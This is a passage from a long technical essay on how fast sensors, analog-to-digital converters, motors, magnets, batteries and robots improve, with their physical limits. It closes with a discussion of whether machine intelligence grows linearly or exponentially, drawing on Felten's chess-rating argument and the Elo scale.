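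*Trends in Low-Power, Digitally Assisted A/D Conversion* (Murmann, 2010) surveyed designs presented at two leading chip conferences between 1997 and 2009. Murmann calculated each design's energy per conversion, which is the power divided by the number of samples per second, and fitted a trend that allowed for differences in precision.

| Measure, 1997–2009 | Time to improve twofold | k |
|---|---|---|
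| Energy per conversion, all designs | 1.9 years | 0.36 |
| Energy per conversion, up to about 12 bits | 1.7 years | 0.41 |
| Energy per conversion, above about 12 bits | 4.4 years | 0.16 |
| Speed × resolution, best three designs each year | 3.6 years | 0.19 |

The efficiency of low- and moderate-precision converters improved at least as fast as computation, while that of high-precision converters improved at less than half the rate. The last row shows the trend in the signal frequency a converter can handle multiplied by the number of levels it can distinguish. Murmann treats this trend as weak evidence because designs from the early 2000s were almost as good as some of the latest.

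#### Why an extra bit costs four times the energy

Heat limits the precise converters. A converter typically stores each sample as charge on a capacitor while it works out the number. The electrons in the circuit are always moving at random because of their heat, so the stored voltage is slightly wrong. The average squared error, or noise power, is

noise power = k_B × T/C

where T is the absolute temperature, C is the capacitance, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that has nothing to do with the improvement rate k. A larger capacitor holds more charge at the same voltage, so the random movement disturbs it less.

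The power of the signal is proportional to the square of its voltage V. Dividing signal by noise gives

SNR ∝ V²/(k_B × T/C) = C × V²/(k_B × T)

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, here measured in power. One more bit halves the distance between neighbouring levels, so the typical voltage error must also halve. Noise power is the square of that error and must fall to a quarter. If the temperature and the signal voltage stay the same, this requires a capacitor four times as large. Charging a capacitor takes energy proportional to C × V², so the energy quadruples too:

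E ∝ C × V² ∝ k_B × T × SNR

The minimum energy in the last expression depends only on the temperature and the accuracy, so smaller transistors cannot lower it. Each extra bit of accuracy multiplies it by four, so going from 12 bits to 16 multiplies it by 256. Cooling the circuit from room temperature to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, divides it by about four, which allows only one extra bit for the same energy.

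Smaller transistors can make a precise converter less efficient. They need a lower supply voltage, which leaves less room for the signal, so the noise must also fall to maintain accuracy. Murmann shows that in a common type of amplifier, the energy needed for a given accuracy rises as the supply voltage falls, if nothing else changes.

Thermal noise is not the main limit in every converter. According to Khanna's (2019) lecture notes, adapted from Murmann's, an extra bit requires twice the power where transistor switching dominates, four times where thermal noise does, and eight times where the problem is small differences between components that should be identical. In the 2010 survey, thermal noise became the main limit at about 12 bits. Below that, much of the energy went into switching transistors, and smaller transistors reduced that energy.

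In 2010, even the precise converters used about 300 times the theoretical minimum energy. Murmann attributes a factor of 5 to 10 to the amplifiers' extra noise, about 20 to their inefficiency in moving charge, and 2 to the part of the voltage range they leave unused. Designers could reduce all of these losses. One popular design avoids such amplifiers by comparing the stored voltage with a series of reference values, narrowing down the answer one bit at a time. By 2015, the best converters used roughly 50 times the minimum, on a slightly stricter definition of it, which left less room for further improvement.

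#### The trend since 2010

The survey's more recent data show a slowdown. *Slowdown in the Energy Efficiency of Analog-to-Digital Converters* (Kanemoto, 2025) plots the survey's data from one of the two conferences up to 2025. The median energy per distinguishable level fell steadily until about 2010, fell more slowly until 2020, and has almost stopped falling since. Kanemoto suggests thermal noise, timing errors and low supply voltages as possible causes.

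A median can stall while the best designs continue to improve. The measure is also calculated as if each extra bit needed twice the energy, but at the thermal limit it needs four times as much, so the measure is biased against precise designs. If engineers now present more precise or faster converters than they used to, the median would understate their progress. The median is still good evidence that the halving every 1.9 years has ended for the typical design.

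Progress looks better over a longer period. *Design Techniques for Energy-Efficient Analog-to-Digital Converters* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best efficiency improved almost a million-fold in 40 years, a k of about 0.34, and that only converters within a limited range of resolutions reach the best values. This figure is compatible with Kanemoto's, since an average over 40 years can hide a slow final decade.

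Timing errors limit the resolution of fast converters, because sampling a rapidly changing signal slightly too early or too late gives the wrong voltage. For a wave of frequency f and a typical timing error of σ seconds, the best possible ratio of signal voltage to error is 1/(2πfσ). An error of 0.1 picoseconds (a tenth of a trillionth of a second) limits a converter to about 10 bits at a frequency of one gigahertz. Doubling the frequency lowers this limit by one bit unless the clock improves too, which is why the survey multiplies speed by resolution.

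Engineers can get around part of the speed limit by using many slower converters that take turns. In February 2026, the Belgian research institute imec presented a 7-bit converter of this kind that takes 175 billion samples a second and uses 2.2 picojoules per sample, as described in Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec unveils 7 bit, 175GS/s massively time-interleaved slope-ADC* (2026). Murmann cites a 6-bit design from 2008 that took 24 billion samples a second at 1.2 watts, or 50 picojoules per sample. In 18 years, speed rose 7-fold (k = 0.11) and energy per sample fell 23-fold (k = 0.17), while resolution rose by one bit. Two designs are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that even the fastest converters have improved more slowly than processors. Imec built its converter for links in data centres, where 7 bits are enough, whereas a precise force sensor needs many more bits and far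 fewer samples a second.

Digital circuits have improved faster than the analog-to-digital converters that supply them with data. Murmann calculates that the energy of one operation in a simple logic gate fell about 325-fold in 12 years, while conversion energy fell 64-fold. Designers responded by using simpler, less accurate analog circuits and correcting their errors digitally. This works better at higher precision. One conversion at 5 bits uses as much energy as about a thousand gate operations, so an elaborate correction would use more energy than it saves. At 16 bits, a conversion uses as much as several million gate operations, and the correction adds almost nothing to the total.

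Processors have also gained in ways that are harder to copy in a sensor. *A Perspective on Analog and Mixed-Signal IC Design Amid Semiconductor Paradigm Shifts* (Manganaro, 2025) cites a breakdown of a 1,000-fold improvement in graphics processors for AI over ten years. Better ways of representing numbers contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, and skipping unnecessary calculations 2, while smaller transistors contributed only 2.5. Much of the factor of 16 came from using less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well. A converter also saves energy if it gives up precision, but then the computer never receives the lost detail.

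Manganaro thinks analog designers could find similar savings by redesigning whole systems instead of single circuits. For example, a converter that samples only when the signal changes can be 4 to more than 10 times as efficient for heartbeats or speech. Kanemoto cut the power use of one wireless device by 72% by sampling brain waves at random moments and having a computer reconstruct the rest. A later version uses 72 microwatts, and its reconstruction error is about 12% of the signal's energy. Both methods work because these signals are predictable or quiet much of the time, but neither makes individual measurements more accurate.

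### Lidar and depth cameras

A lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and timing its return. The HDL-64E, the spinning roof-mounted unit on many early self-driving cars, cost about $75,000 when the American company Velodyne introduced it in 2007. In late 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced that its ATX unit for ordinary cars would sell for less than $200 from 2025. That is a 375-fold fall in price over 18 years, or a k of 0.33, the same as for computation.

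The Velodyne unit scanned all the way round, while the ATX scans only forward, so a car would need about three of them to cover every direction. At $600 for three, the price fell 125-fold and k is 0.27. The early unit was also a specialised instrument that few people bought, and some of the fall came from mass production. Even so, lidar shows that the price of a sensor can fall nearly as fast as the price of computing once carmakers order it in bulk.

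Distance measurement has tighter limits. Eye-safety rules cap laser power, and the light that returns from a large surface falls with the square of the distance. To double its range with the same laser, a lidar needs a receiver with four times the light-collecting area or a detector that works with a quarter of the light.

Depth cameras, which measure distance at every pixel, face a similar constraint. Microsoft's *Moore's Law for ToF Pixels* (2021) explains it for cameras that send out rapidly flickering light and measure how far the flicker has shifted when it returns. If most of the noise comes from background light and the pixel already uses nearly all the photons it receives, halving the pixel's area halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2, so the error in distance grows by 41%. An ordinary camera with smaller pixels may still give an acceptable picture, but a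 robot reaching for a cup needs an accurate distance.

Designers can compensate by making the light flicker faster. The same shift then corresponds to a shorter distance, so doubling the frequency halves the error. A 41% increase would cancel the loss from halving the pixel. But faster flicker uses more power and requires the pixel to respond faster. Microsoft reports that its pixels still separated light from dark with 78% contrast at 320 million cycles a second. At that frequency the pattern repeats every 47 centimetres, so the camera has to combine several frequencies to tell a near object from a far one.

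### Touch

Touch sensors have not become cheaper or more numerous to a comparable extent. *Tactile Robotics* (Lepora, 2025) traces their history through almost 150 review articles. In the 1960s, engineers at MIT filmed the inside of a flexible skin and showed its deformation on a television screen. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wanted a robot hand with a sense of touch that could stack blocks, but his group could not solve the practical problems and simulated the blocks on a computer instead.

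In the early 1980s, Leon Harmon, a pioneer of computer vision, sent questionnaires to researchers and companies, and 90% of the more than 50 who replied felt strongly that robots needed touch. One executive thought it could enlarge the market for robot arms about tenfold. By the middle of the decade, several companies sold touch sensors for $2,000 to $4,000, or $6,000 to $12,000 in 2025 money. Lepora finds similar prices for the sensors of the 2000s. The price of a touch sensor hardly changed over a period in which the price of a given amount of computing fell more than a thousandfold.

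The number of sensing points grew slowly too. In the mid-1980s, the larger electrical arrays had 256 points, in 16 rows of 16. In the 2000s, experimental arrays reached 1,024, which is a k of about 0.07 over 20 years. Commercial robot fingertips often had far fewer, between 12 and 78, though they had to fit a curved finger. Human fingertips have about 330 touch receptors per square centimetre, the sum of the densities Lepora gives for the four main types.

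Lepora calls the years from 1995 to 2009 the "tactile winter". Fewer reviews of touch sensing appeared, while submissions to the main robotics conference grew from under 900 a year to over 2,100. The number of reviews indicates interest in the field rather than how well the sensors performed, and companies kept releasing touch sensors for robot hands. But researchers had by then tried sensors based on electrical resistance, capacitance, magnetism, light and other effects, and none had emerged as the best. Some early optimists had also underestimated how hard it would be to make a practical robot skin.

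Cameras had no such problem after the 1990s, because almost every camera used one of two kinds of chip. In a 2008 survey that Lepora quotes, Mark Cutkosky and colleagues gave the lack of a comparable standard chip for touch as one reason for its slow progress. Several differences between touch and sight make such a chip difficult to design:

- A camera can sit in one protected place behind a lens. A touch sensor has to cover a large, curved, moving surface and survive repeated contact.
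- A camera measures light. Touch includes pressure, sideways force, slip, texture, hardness and temperature, and engineers do not agree on which of these a robot hand most needs.
- Soft materials protect the sensor and improve its grip, but they respond with a delay and may not return to exactly the same shape, so the same touch can produce different readings.

The market made these difficulties worse. Phones made good cameras cheap, but they didn't make good touch sensors cheap. Touchscreens are rigid sheets that mainly detect where a finger is, which is little use to a robot that has to feel how hard it is gripping. Factories avoided tasks that needed a delicate touch because no robot could do them, so few customers would pay for better touch sensors.

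Since the mid-2010s, researchers have increasingly put a small camera inside a robot's fingertip, where it films the inner surface of a soft skin. One such sensor, GelSight, measures the shape of whatever presses on the skin from changes in reflected light. Another, TacTip, tracks markers on small pins. A group in Wales built a sensor of this type with 128 by 256 pixels in the 1980s, but the design became practical later, with cheap webcams and then phone cameras, 3D printers that could make the skins, and neural networks that could interpret the images. Lepora suggests that the camera chip may be the standard part that touch sensing had lacked.

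Robot hands with high-resolution touch sensors in their fingertips can now turn objects over between their fingers, which Lepora describes as a step change. A touch sensor that uses a camera needs room for a lens and lighting, so it suits a fingertip better than a thin skin over an arm. Its accuracy also depends on its soft material, which does not improve when the camera does. A camera running at 60 frames a second can follow vibrations only up to 30 cycles a second, while some receptors in human skin respond to 500 or more. Many groups are developing thin electronic skins to cover larger areas, but an affordable one that is easy to use is not yet widely available.

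## How fast actuators and batteries improve, and what limits them

In the MIT data, motors improve by 3.1% a year in power per kilogram, and power is torque multiplied by speed. Georgiev (2019) explains in *Towards High Performance Robotic Actuation* that motors easily exceed muscle in power per kilogram, but only at very high speeds. Torque density is the better measure for a robot's slow-turning joints.

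### How a motor makes torque

A wire that carries current across a magnetic field feels a sideways force. In most robot motors, permanent magnets on the rotor supply the field, and copper coils on the fixed part, the stator, carry the current. The torque from each wire is

T = B × I × L × r

where B is the strength of the field in tesla, I the current, L the length of the wire and r its distance from the axis.

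Steel guides the field from the magnets through the coils and back. Its atoms behave like small magnets that line up with the field. Once nearly all of them have lined up, the steel is saturated and barely strengthens the field any further. Ordinary motor steel saturates at about 2 tesla. *High Torque Density PCB Axial Flux Permanent Magnet Motor for Micro Robots* (2025) uses a special material with a limit of 2.4 tesla. Once the steel is saturated, carrying twice the magnetic flux requires twice the cross-section of steel, which adds weight. The steel also takes up space that copper could fill, so a stronger field leaves less room for current.

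Heat limits the current a motor can carry. A coil with resistance R and current I produces I² × R of heat, while torque rises only in proportion to I, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. *Robotics Electric Actuators* (Boldea, Tutelea and colleagues, 2020) gives calculated figures for a motor 71 millimetres across. The motor can produce 2.15 newton-metres continuously with 6.7 watts of heat. It can also produce 7.5 newton-metres with 129 watts of heat, but only for 10% of the time, and even then its coils reach 123°C within five minutes. Producing 3.5 times the torque therefore generates 19 times the heat. The square law accounts for a factor of 12, and the higher resistance of hot copper accounts for part of the rest.

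A torque density figure is therefore of little use without the motor's heat output at that torque. Georgiev compares stationary motors that each give off 100 watts of heat. At that level, one simulated design produces 5.72 newton-metres and weighs about half a kilogram, counting only its magnets, steel and copper, which gives 11.25 newton-metres per kilogram. At 25 watts it would produce half as much torque.

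Even this is far too little to drive a large joint directly. Sunbeam (2025) suggests in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* that a humanoid's knee needs about 150 newton-metres of continuous torque to lift boxes for several minutes. That would take 26 of these motors, which together would weigh 13 kilograms and give off 2.6 kilowatts of heat.

### Magnets are close to their limit

Engineers rate a permanent magnet by its energy product, which indicates how much energy its field can hold per unit volume of magnet. The best energy product doubled about every 12 years for much of the twentieth century (k = 0.058), according to *Hard Magnetic Materials* (Coey, 2011). A cobalt shortage led to the last big improvement. The price of cobalt, an ingredient of the strongest magnets at the time, rose sixfold in two years in the late 1970s, so researchers looked for a substitute. In 1982 Masato Sagawa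 and John Croat discovered magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron (Coey, 2020, *Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets*).

According to ASM International (2023), a society for materials engineers, Sagawa's magnets reached 320 kilojoules per cubic metre, compared with 240 for the samarium-cobalt magnets of the time. *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development* (2019) gives 470 for current neodymium magnets and 515 as the theoretical limit for the material. The rise from 320 to 470 took almost four decades, which gives a k of about 0.01. Most of the rise came early, since Coey found no significant improvement in the 20 years before 2011.

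The effect on torque is smaller still, because the field grows roughly as the square root of the energy product. This follows from the limit on the energy product, μ₀ × M²/4, where M is the material's magnetisation and μ₀ is a constant. The gain since 1982 has strengthened the field by about 21%, and closing the remaining gap to 515 would add less than 5%.

A new material could raise the limit, but there is no obvious candidate. Coey calls rare-earth magnets a "mature technology" and says that the most promising idea, a fine mixture of two kinds of magnetic material, has proved very difficult to make. Trinity College Dublin's *The Seven Magnetic Moments* calls even one more doubling of the energy product doubtful. Recent progress has been mainly in cost and resistance to heat. In 2011, magnet grades for electric cars contained 5% of scarcer elements such as dysprosium, which kept them magnetic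 when hot but doubled the cost of the raw materials. Researchers have since developed grades with little or none of these elements.

### Wider motors

Designers have found larger gains by changing the motor's shape. *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robot Hand* (2023) reports that if a motor is a thin ring and only its radius r increases, its mass grows as r, its torque as r², and its rotor's inertia (resistance to changes in speed) as r³. Doubling the radius gives four times the torque for twice the mass, so torque per kilogram doubles. Torque per litre stays the same if the hole in the middle counts as part of the motor, though designers can use the hole for gears or bearings.

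*Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton with High Backdrivability* (2020) reports building a flat motor of this kind with 11 times the torque per kilogram of a standard one. Boldea and colleagues describe a motor that contains a magnetic gear, in which magnets transmit the torque without touching. Its designers calculated 53 newton-metres of torque per litre and measured 43 on a prototype.

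| Motor | Torque density | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flat motor | 0.7 Nm/kg | Nominal rating |
| Custom exoskeleton motor | 8 Nm/kg | Nominal rating |
| Georgiev's half-kilogram design | 11.25 Nm/kg | Simulated, 100 W of heat, without housing |
| Boldea's 71 mm motor, continuous | 10.75 Nm/litre | Calculated, 6.7 W of heat |
| The same motor, 10% of the time | 37.65 Nm/litre | Calculated, 129 W of heat |
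| Motor with magnetic gear | 43 Nm/litre | Measured, 160 W of heat in the copper |

The factor of 11 compares a catalogue motor with one designed for the job, so it isn't evidence that motors are improving quickly. A robot maker that switches to wide motors gains the benefit once, and the width of the robot's joints then limits further gains.

### What gears cost

A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint. With a ratio of N, it multiplies torque by N and divides speed by N. Without friction, a ratio of 26 would let one of Georgiev's half-kilogram motors supply the 150 newton-metres for the knee. Denain and Rivière (2026) write in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers.

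Gears add weight and friction, and they increase the motor's inertia as felt at the joint. With a gear ratio of N, the motor has to accelerate N times as fast as the joint, which takes N times the torque. The gears multiply that torque by N again at the joint, so the inertia grows by a factor of N². A ratio of 10 multiplies it by 100, and a ratio of 160 by 25,600. A person pushing on a highly geared joint can hardly move it, and when a robot's foot hits the ground, the gear teeth take the shock.

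Low gearing has the opposite problem. To hold the same load with a ratio of 10 instead of 160, the same motor must produce 16 times the torque and 256 times the heat. Changing only the gear ratio therefore improves one property by exactly the factor by which it worsens the other.

A wider motor improves this trade-off. *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) considers motors of equal mass, for which torque grows in proportion to the radius and inertia in proportion to its square. Doubling the radius halves the gear ratio the joint needs. The motor's inertia quadruples, but its contribution at the joint stays the same because that also depends on the square of the gear ratio. The lower ratio allows simpler gears.

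### Four ways to drive a joint

**High gearing** suits slow, precise movement. RoboSimian, a four-limbed robot from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has a gear ratio of 160 at every joint. Georgiev notes that friction in its gears prevents it from controlling the force at each joint, and that an impact could damage it permanently.

**Springs in series** with the gears soften impacts and let the robot calculate torque from how far they twist. But they also delay the response, and Georgiev says such joints typically cannot follow changes in force faster than about 10 cycles a second. Sunbeam sets a target of 8 cycles a second for an ankle in walking and 10 for a wrist in reaching, so a spring may be good enough for walking, but with little margin. Georgiev thinks better control software cannot overcome the problem, and found no robot with springs that had shown fast, precise movement by 2019.

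**Quasi-direct drives** combine a wide motor with a low gear ratio, often 10 or less. Because the gears have little friction, torque at the joint is nearly proportional to the motor's current, so the robot needs no separate force sensor. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in four-legged and humanoid robots with these drives, including Unitree's. When a running four-legged robot lands, the force on it can reach three times its weight. Robots with these drives can run and jump because their legs yield slightly on landing.

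As a result, these actuators heat up even when they are holding still. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes actuators that needed two fans at each joint. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019) reports that a robot arm called Blue can hold two kilograms at full stretch for about two minutes, but then has to rest for seven.

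**Hydraulic drives** push fluid through valves into the joints. They are powerful for their weight, and Boston Dynamics used them in its early BigDog and Atlas robots. But they leak, make noise, waste energy and need regular maintenance. Frey and colleagues report that interest in them has fallen. Artificial muscles might eventually be lighter and softer than motors, but they are not yet durable or controllable enough for commercial robots.

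The move from high gearing to quasi-direct drives made robots much more agile, even though magnets had hardly improved. A machine's abilities can therefore improve rapidly while its components improve slowly, at least while better arrangements of existing parts remain to be found.

### Comparing robots with people

The Unitree H2's legs have a listed maximum torque of 360 newton-metres, while a 75-kilogram person's knee produces 225 to 255 when lifting a box. The higher figure does not make the robot stronger in practice. Sunbeam points out that manufacturers often quote a peak torque that a motor can sustain for less than half a second. If the H2's motors had the same ratio of burst to continuous torque as Boldea's example, its legs could sustain only about 100 newton-metres.

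Sunbeam proposes a Human-Level Actuation Score to replace such comparisons. It combines six factors, each between 0 and 1:

| Factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of the human range of motion that the joint covers | 0.1 |
| Share of the necessary axes that the robot can move independently | 0.1 |
| Share of the task in which the joint matches human torque and power at once | 0.5 |
| Speed of response to torque commands | 0.1 |
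| Energy efficiency | 0.1 |
| Ability to sustain the torque without overheating | 0.1 |

The evaluator calculates the weighted sum for each joint, then averages over joints and tasks according to their importance. A person scores 1 by definition. For the third factor, the robot has to match human torque and power at the same angle and speed, so a joint that is strong when still and fast when unloaded doesn't get credit for being strong and fast at once. Conditions in which people do more work get more weight.

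The only result so far is for an invented robot with made-up measurements. Its ankle matches a walking person's at three of five speeds, which gives the robot 0.546 on the third factor. Its overall score is 0.636, which drops to 0.515 when Sunbeam raises the human requirement by 10%. No real humanoid has a score, so there is no trend to report.

The example also shows weaknesses in the method. On stairs, the robot's hip and knee match human performance in less than 9% of the task, but the robot still scores 0.539 because the other factors are nearly perfect. Sunbeam recommends minimum scores for essential tasks, which would catch this. A more basic problem is that the example requires 30 to 34 newton-metres from the ankle, while the paper's table of human data gives 90 to 143 for the same movement. With the higher requirement, the ankle would fail at all five speeds and the overall score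 would fall to about 0.58.

### Hands

A hand needs many motors in a small space, but halving every dimension of a motor cuts its torque to an eighth. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, describes the resulting compromise. Motors inside the fingers and palm give simple, accurate control but little force, and they overheat easily. Motors in the forearm can be larger, but they have to pull the fingers with tendons, which stretch, rub and need regular adjustment. Many hands launched in 2026 use tendons for a strong grip and small motors in the palm for sideways movement.

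The leading robot hands now have about 20 to 22 joints that move independently. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 such joints had stable grasp rates 15% to 38% higher than hands with 6 to 15, with little further gain beyond 23. This was a manufacturer's own study, but several cheap hands can already perform all 33 grasps in a standard list, which also suggests that the number of joints is no longer the main limit.

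Durability may limit robotic hands. An open-source hand called ORCA completed 10,000 cycles without failure, and the maker of the Wuji Hand claims more than 300,000. At one grasp every ten seconds, 10,000 cycles take about 28 hours and 300,000 take about 830 hours, or about 100 eight-hour shifts.

### Batteries

The first commercial lithium-ion cells, which Sony introduced in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram. Good cells for electric cars now store 250 to 300. This is an improvement of about 3.5% a year (k ≈ 0.035), close to Benson's estimate of 3.4% and half the 7.0% in the later MIT data.

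Battery prices have fallen much faster than energy per kilogram has risen. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, more than 90% below its 2010 level after inflation, which gives a k of at least 0.15. Energy per dollar and energy per kilogram improved at similar rates in Koh and Magee's data, but energy per dollar has since improved faster, as carmakers' orders made batteries cheaper without making them much lighter.

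A robot's running time depends mainly on the weight of its battery. Tesla said in 2022 that its humanoid prototype used about 100 watts when sitting and 500 when walking briskly. At 500 watts, the 0.972 kilowatt-hours in Unitree's H2 Plus would last 1.9 hours. A larger battery helps less than its capacity suggests, because the robot has to carry it. If power use is proportional to total weight, the running time is

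t = e × m/(p × (M + m))

where m is the mass of the battery, M the mass of the rest of the robot, e the energy per kilogram of battery and p the power the robot uses per kilogram. Take a 65-kilogram robot that uses 7 watts per kilogram, with a complete battery pack that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Five kilograms of battery last 2 hours and ten kilograms last 3.8. An eight-hour shift of continuous walking takes 25 kilograms, more than a third of the weight of the rest of the robot.

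At car-battery prices, those 25 kilograms of batteries would cost only about $550, so cheaper batteries would hardly extend the running time. Doubling the energy per kilogram would cut the battery's weight to 11 kilograms, but at the rate of improvement since 1991, that would take 20 years. In a factory, the robot can swap its battery or recharge during the shift, so the limit matters most for work far from a power supply.

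### Robot prices

Whole robots have also become cheaper much faster than their motors have improved. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that the average price of an industrial robot fell from about $69,000 in 2005 to $27,000 in 2017, a k of 0.08. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, and that the cheapest now cost about $1,600. Boston Dynamics' Spot cost $74,500 when it went on general sale in 2020, but it is larger and carries more, which explains part of the price difference.

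The same caution applies to humanoids. Unitree priced its H1 at up to $90,000 in 2023, the G1 from $16,000 in 2024 and the R1 from $5,900 in 2025. The basic G1 is much smaller than the H1, and its knee has a maximum torque of 90 newton-metres, compared with 360 for the H1. The price fell by 82% from the H1 to the G1, but the price per newton-metre of knee torque fell by only 29%, from $250 to $178.

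Robot hands offer a fairer comparison, because cheaper ones can still have many joints. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, long a standard research model, costs more than $100,000. Pei lists a hand with 22 independent joints for about $6,500, a simpler one with six for about $930, and open-source designs for a few hundred dollars. These hands vary widely in strength and durability, so price per joint is only a rough guide.

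Prices can fall quickly because the limits on magnets and heat do not apply to the cost of making a motor or a gear. Factories can make reducers without clean rooms because they need only micrometre precision, whereas chips need nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière also attribute the low prices to Chinese suppliers that accept lower profits and work close to their customers. Cutting profit margins can lower prices only so far, but savings from larger production runs may continue. Most buyers of humanoids still want them for research or marketing, so the low prices do not yet show that a robot can do a worker's job at a competitive cost.

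## What it means for intelligence to grow linearly or exponentially

"Linear growth" in machine intelligence can mean that capability rises in proportion to computing power, or that it rises by the same amount every year. These claims differ because computing power grows exponentially. If computing power C grows as C₀·e^(kt), how capability changes over time depends on how it relates to C. The table uses k = 0.33, the measured rate for electronic computation, and c = C/C₀, the growth in computing power since the start.

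| Relation | Capability | Path over time | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log₂ c | straight line | +4.8 points | +9.5 points |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | c^0.5 | slower exponential, e^(0.5kt) | 5.2 times | 27 times |
| Linear | c | exponential at the same rate, e^(kt) | 27 times | 735 times |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | c^1.5 | faster exponential, e^(1.5kt) | 141 times | 20,000 times |
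| Exponential | e^(c−1) | double exponential | 200 billion times | 10³¹⁹ times |

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence, I, roughly equals the logarithm of the resources, C, used to train and run it. He adds that the value of further intelligence grows super-exponentially. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, as e^(bI) with I = ln C, it would equal C^b, which is a power law. On Altman's claim, value would therefore grow faster than any power law in resources. He gives no data for the claim about value, which he uses to explain why investment need not slow down.

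Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to the linear relation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he wrote that AI improves at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. He rated insects, people and machines by the number of instructions per second it would take to imitate them. His equations for runaway growth include an exponential, V = e^W, but V is computer speed and W is knowledge, so knowledge is the logarithm of speed.

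### Felten's argument from chess

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, made the best-known case for slow growth in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018. He was responding to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

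The opening post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, rejects the idea that growth could become infinitely fast, partly because almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human output has done so over the long run. The population's growth rate, for example, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%. Christiano's point is a good one, and Nagy and colleagues also found faster-than-exponential growth in long records of computing, but Felten's main argument doesn't depend on such growth being rare.

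That argument comes in the second post for Princeton CITP. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. Designing better machines might work the same way, with exponential increases in a machine's intelligence producing only linear increases in its skill as a designer. Felten writes this as a rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

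dI/dT = ln I

Rearranging gives dI/ln I = dT. When I is large, ln I changes very slowly, so the left side adds up to about I/ln I, and

I ≈ T·ln I

Taking logarithms gives ln I = ln T + ln(ln I). The last term is small compared with the others, so I ≈ T·ln T. This is about 6,900 at T = 1,000 and about 15,200 at T = 2,000. Doubling the time therefore multiplies intelligence by 2.2, only slightly more than linear growth would.

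As a specialist in how much extra computing improves results, Felten finds it very plausible that machine design resembles chess, though he does not claim to know that it does. He concludes that people who expect an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design is different.

### What a chess rating measures

Chess players use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference D between two ratings. The stronger player's expected points, divided by the weaker player's, are

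odds = 10^(D/400)

A player with a lead of 100 Elo points is expected to score 64%, and a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. Felten estimates that computer ratings have historically risen by about 50 points a year, which multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, each year. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds, with k = 0.29, not far below the 0.33 for computation. Over 30 years, ratings rise by 1,500 points and the odds improve 5,600-fold.

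The same conversion works for any resource. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) defines strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that the first beats the second. If each tenfold increase in a resource adds s rating points, strength grows as the resource to the power s/400. The paper reports an exponent of 0.55 for programs that taught themselves Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports a gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in training for the board game Hex, an exponent of 1.25.

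Jones also uses a toy contest to show that ratings can mislead. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's computing power draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it wins two thirds of the time. Strength is exactly proportional to computing power, yet the rating follows the familiar logarithmic curve, rising 400 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this slope as a benchmark for language-model agents because independent repeated attempts would produce it.

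Chess shows some diminishing returns to computing power even when strength is measured by the odds of winning. Computing power grew 60% a year by Felten's figure, while the odds grew 33% a year. If hardware caused all of the improvement, the odds rose as computing power to an exponent of about 0.6. The exponent is lower if better algorithms caused some of it. Under such a power law, strength still grows exponentially when computing power does.

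Felten addresses this objection in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018). He calls the stretched scale "ExpElo" and agrees that it predicts results equally well. He still considers Elo the natural measure, because chess officials adopted it long before debates about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These facts show that the scale is convenient for sorting people, but not that going from 2,000 to 2,200 is the same size of improvement as going from 3,000 to 3,200, or that either measures skill at designing computers.

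A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that the only real fact is the order of the players, so the growth rate of any rating is arbitrary. This is mathematically right for a scale that only ranks. Applying any increasing function to the ratings keeps the players in the same order, and a suitable function turns linear growth into exponential growth or the reverse. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) produces Elo ratings for programs that have no opponent by comparing their scores in each test environment as if they had played a match. It then fits a straight line to these ratings against the logarithm of computing power, because Elo is already logarithmic.

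#### The ceiling

Felten also predicted that chess ratings would soon stop rising on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves. It plays roughly half its games without error and averages half a point in those, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect player. A perfect player would therefore be rated at most about 200 points higher.

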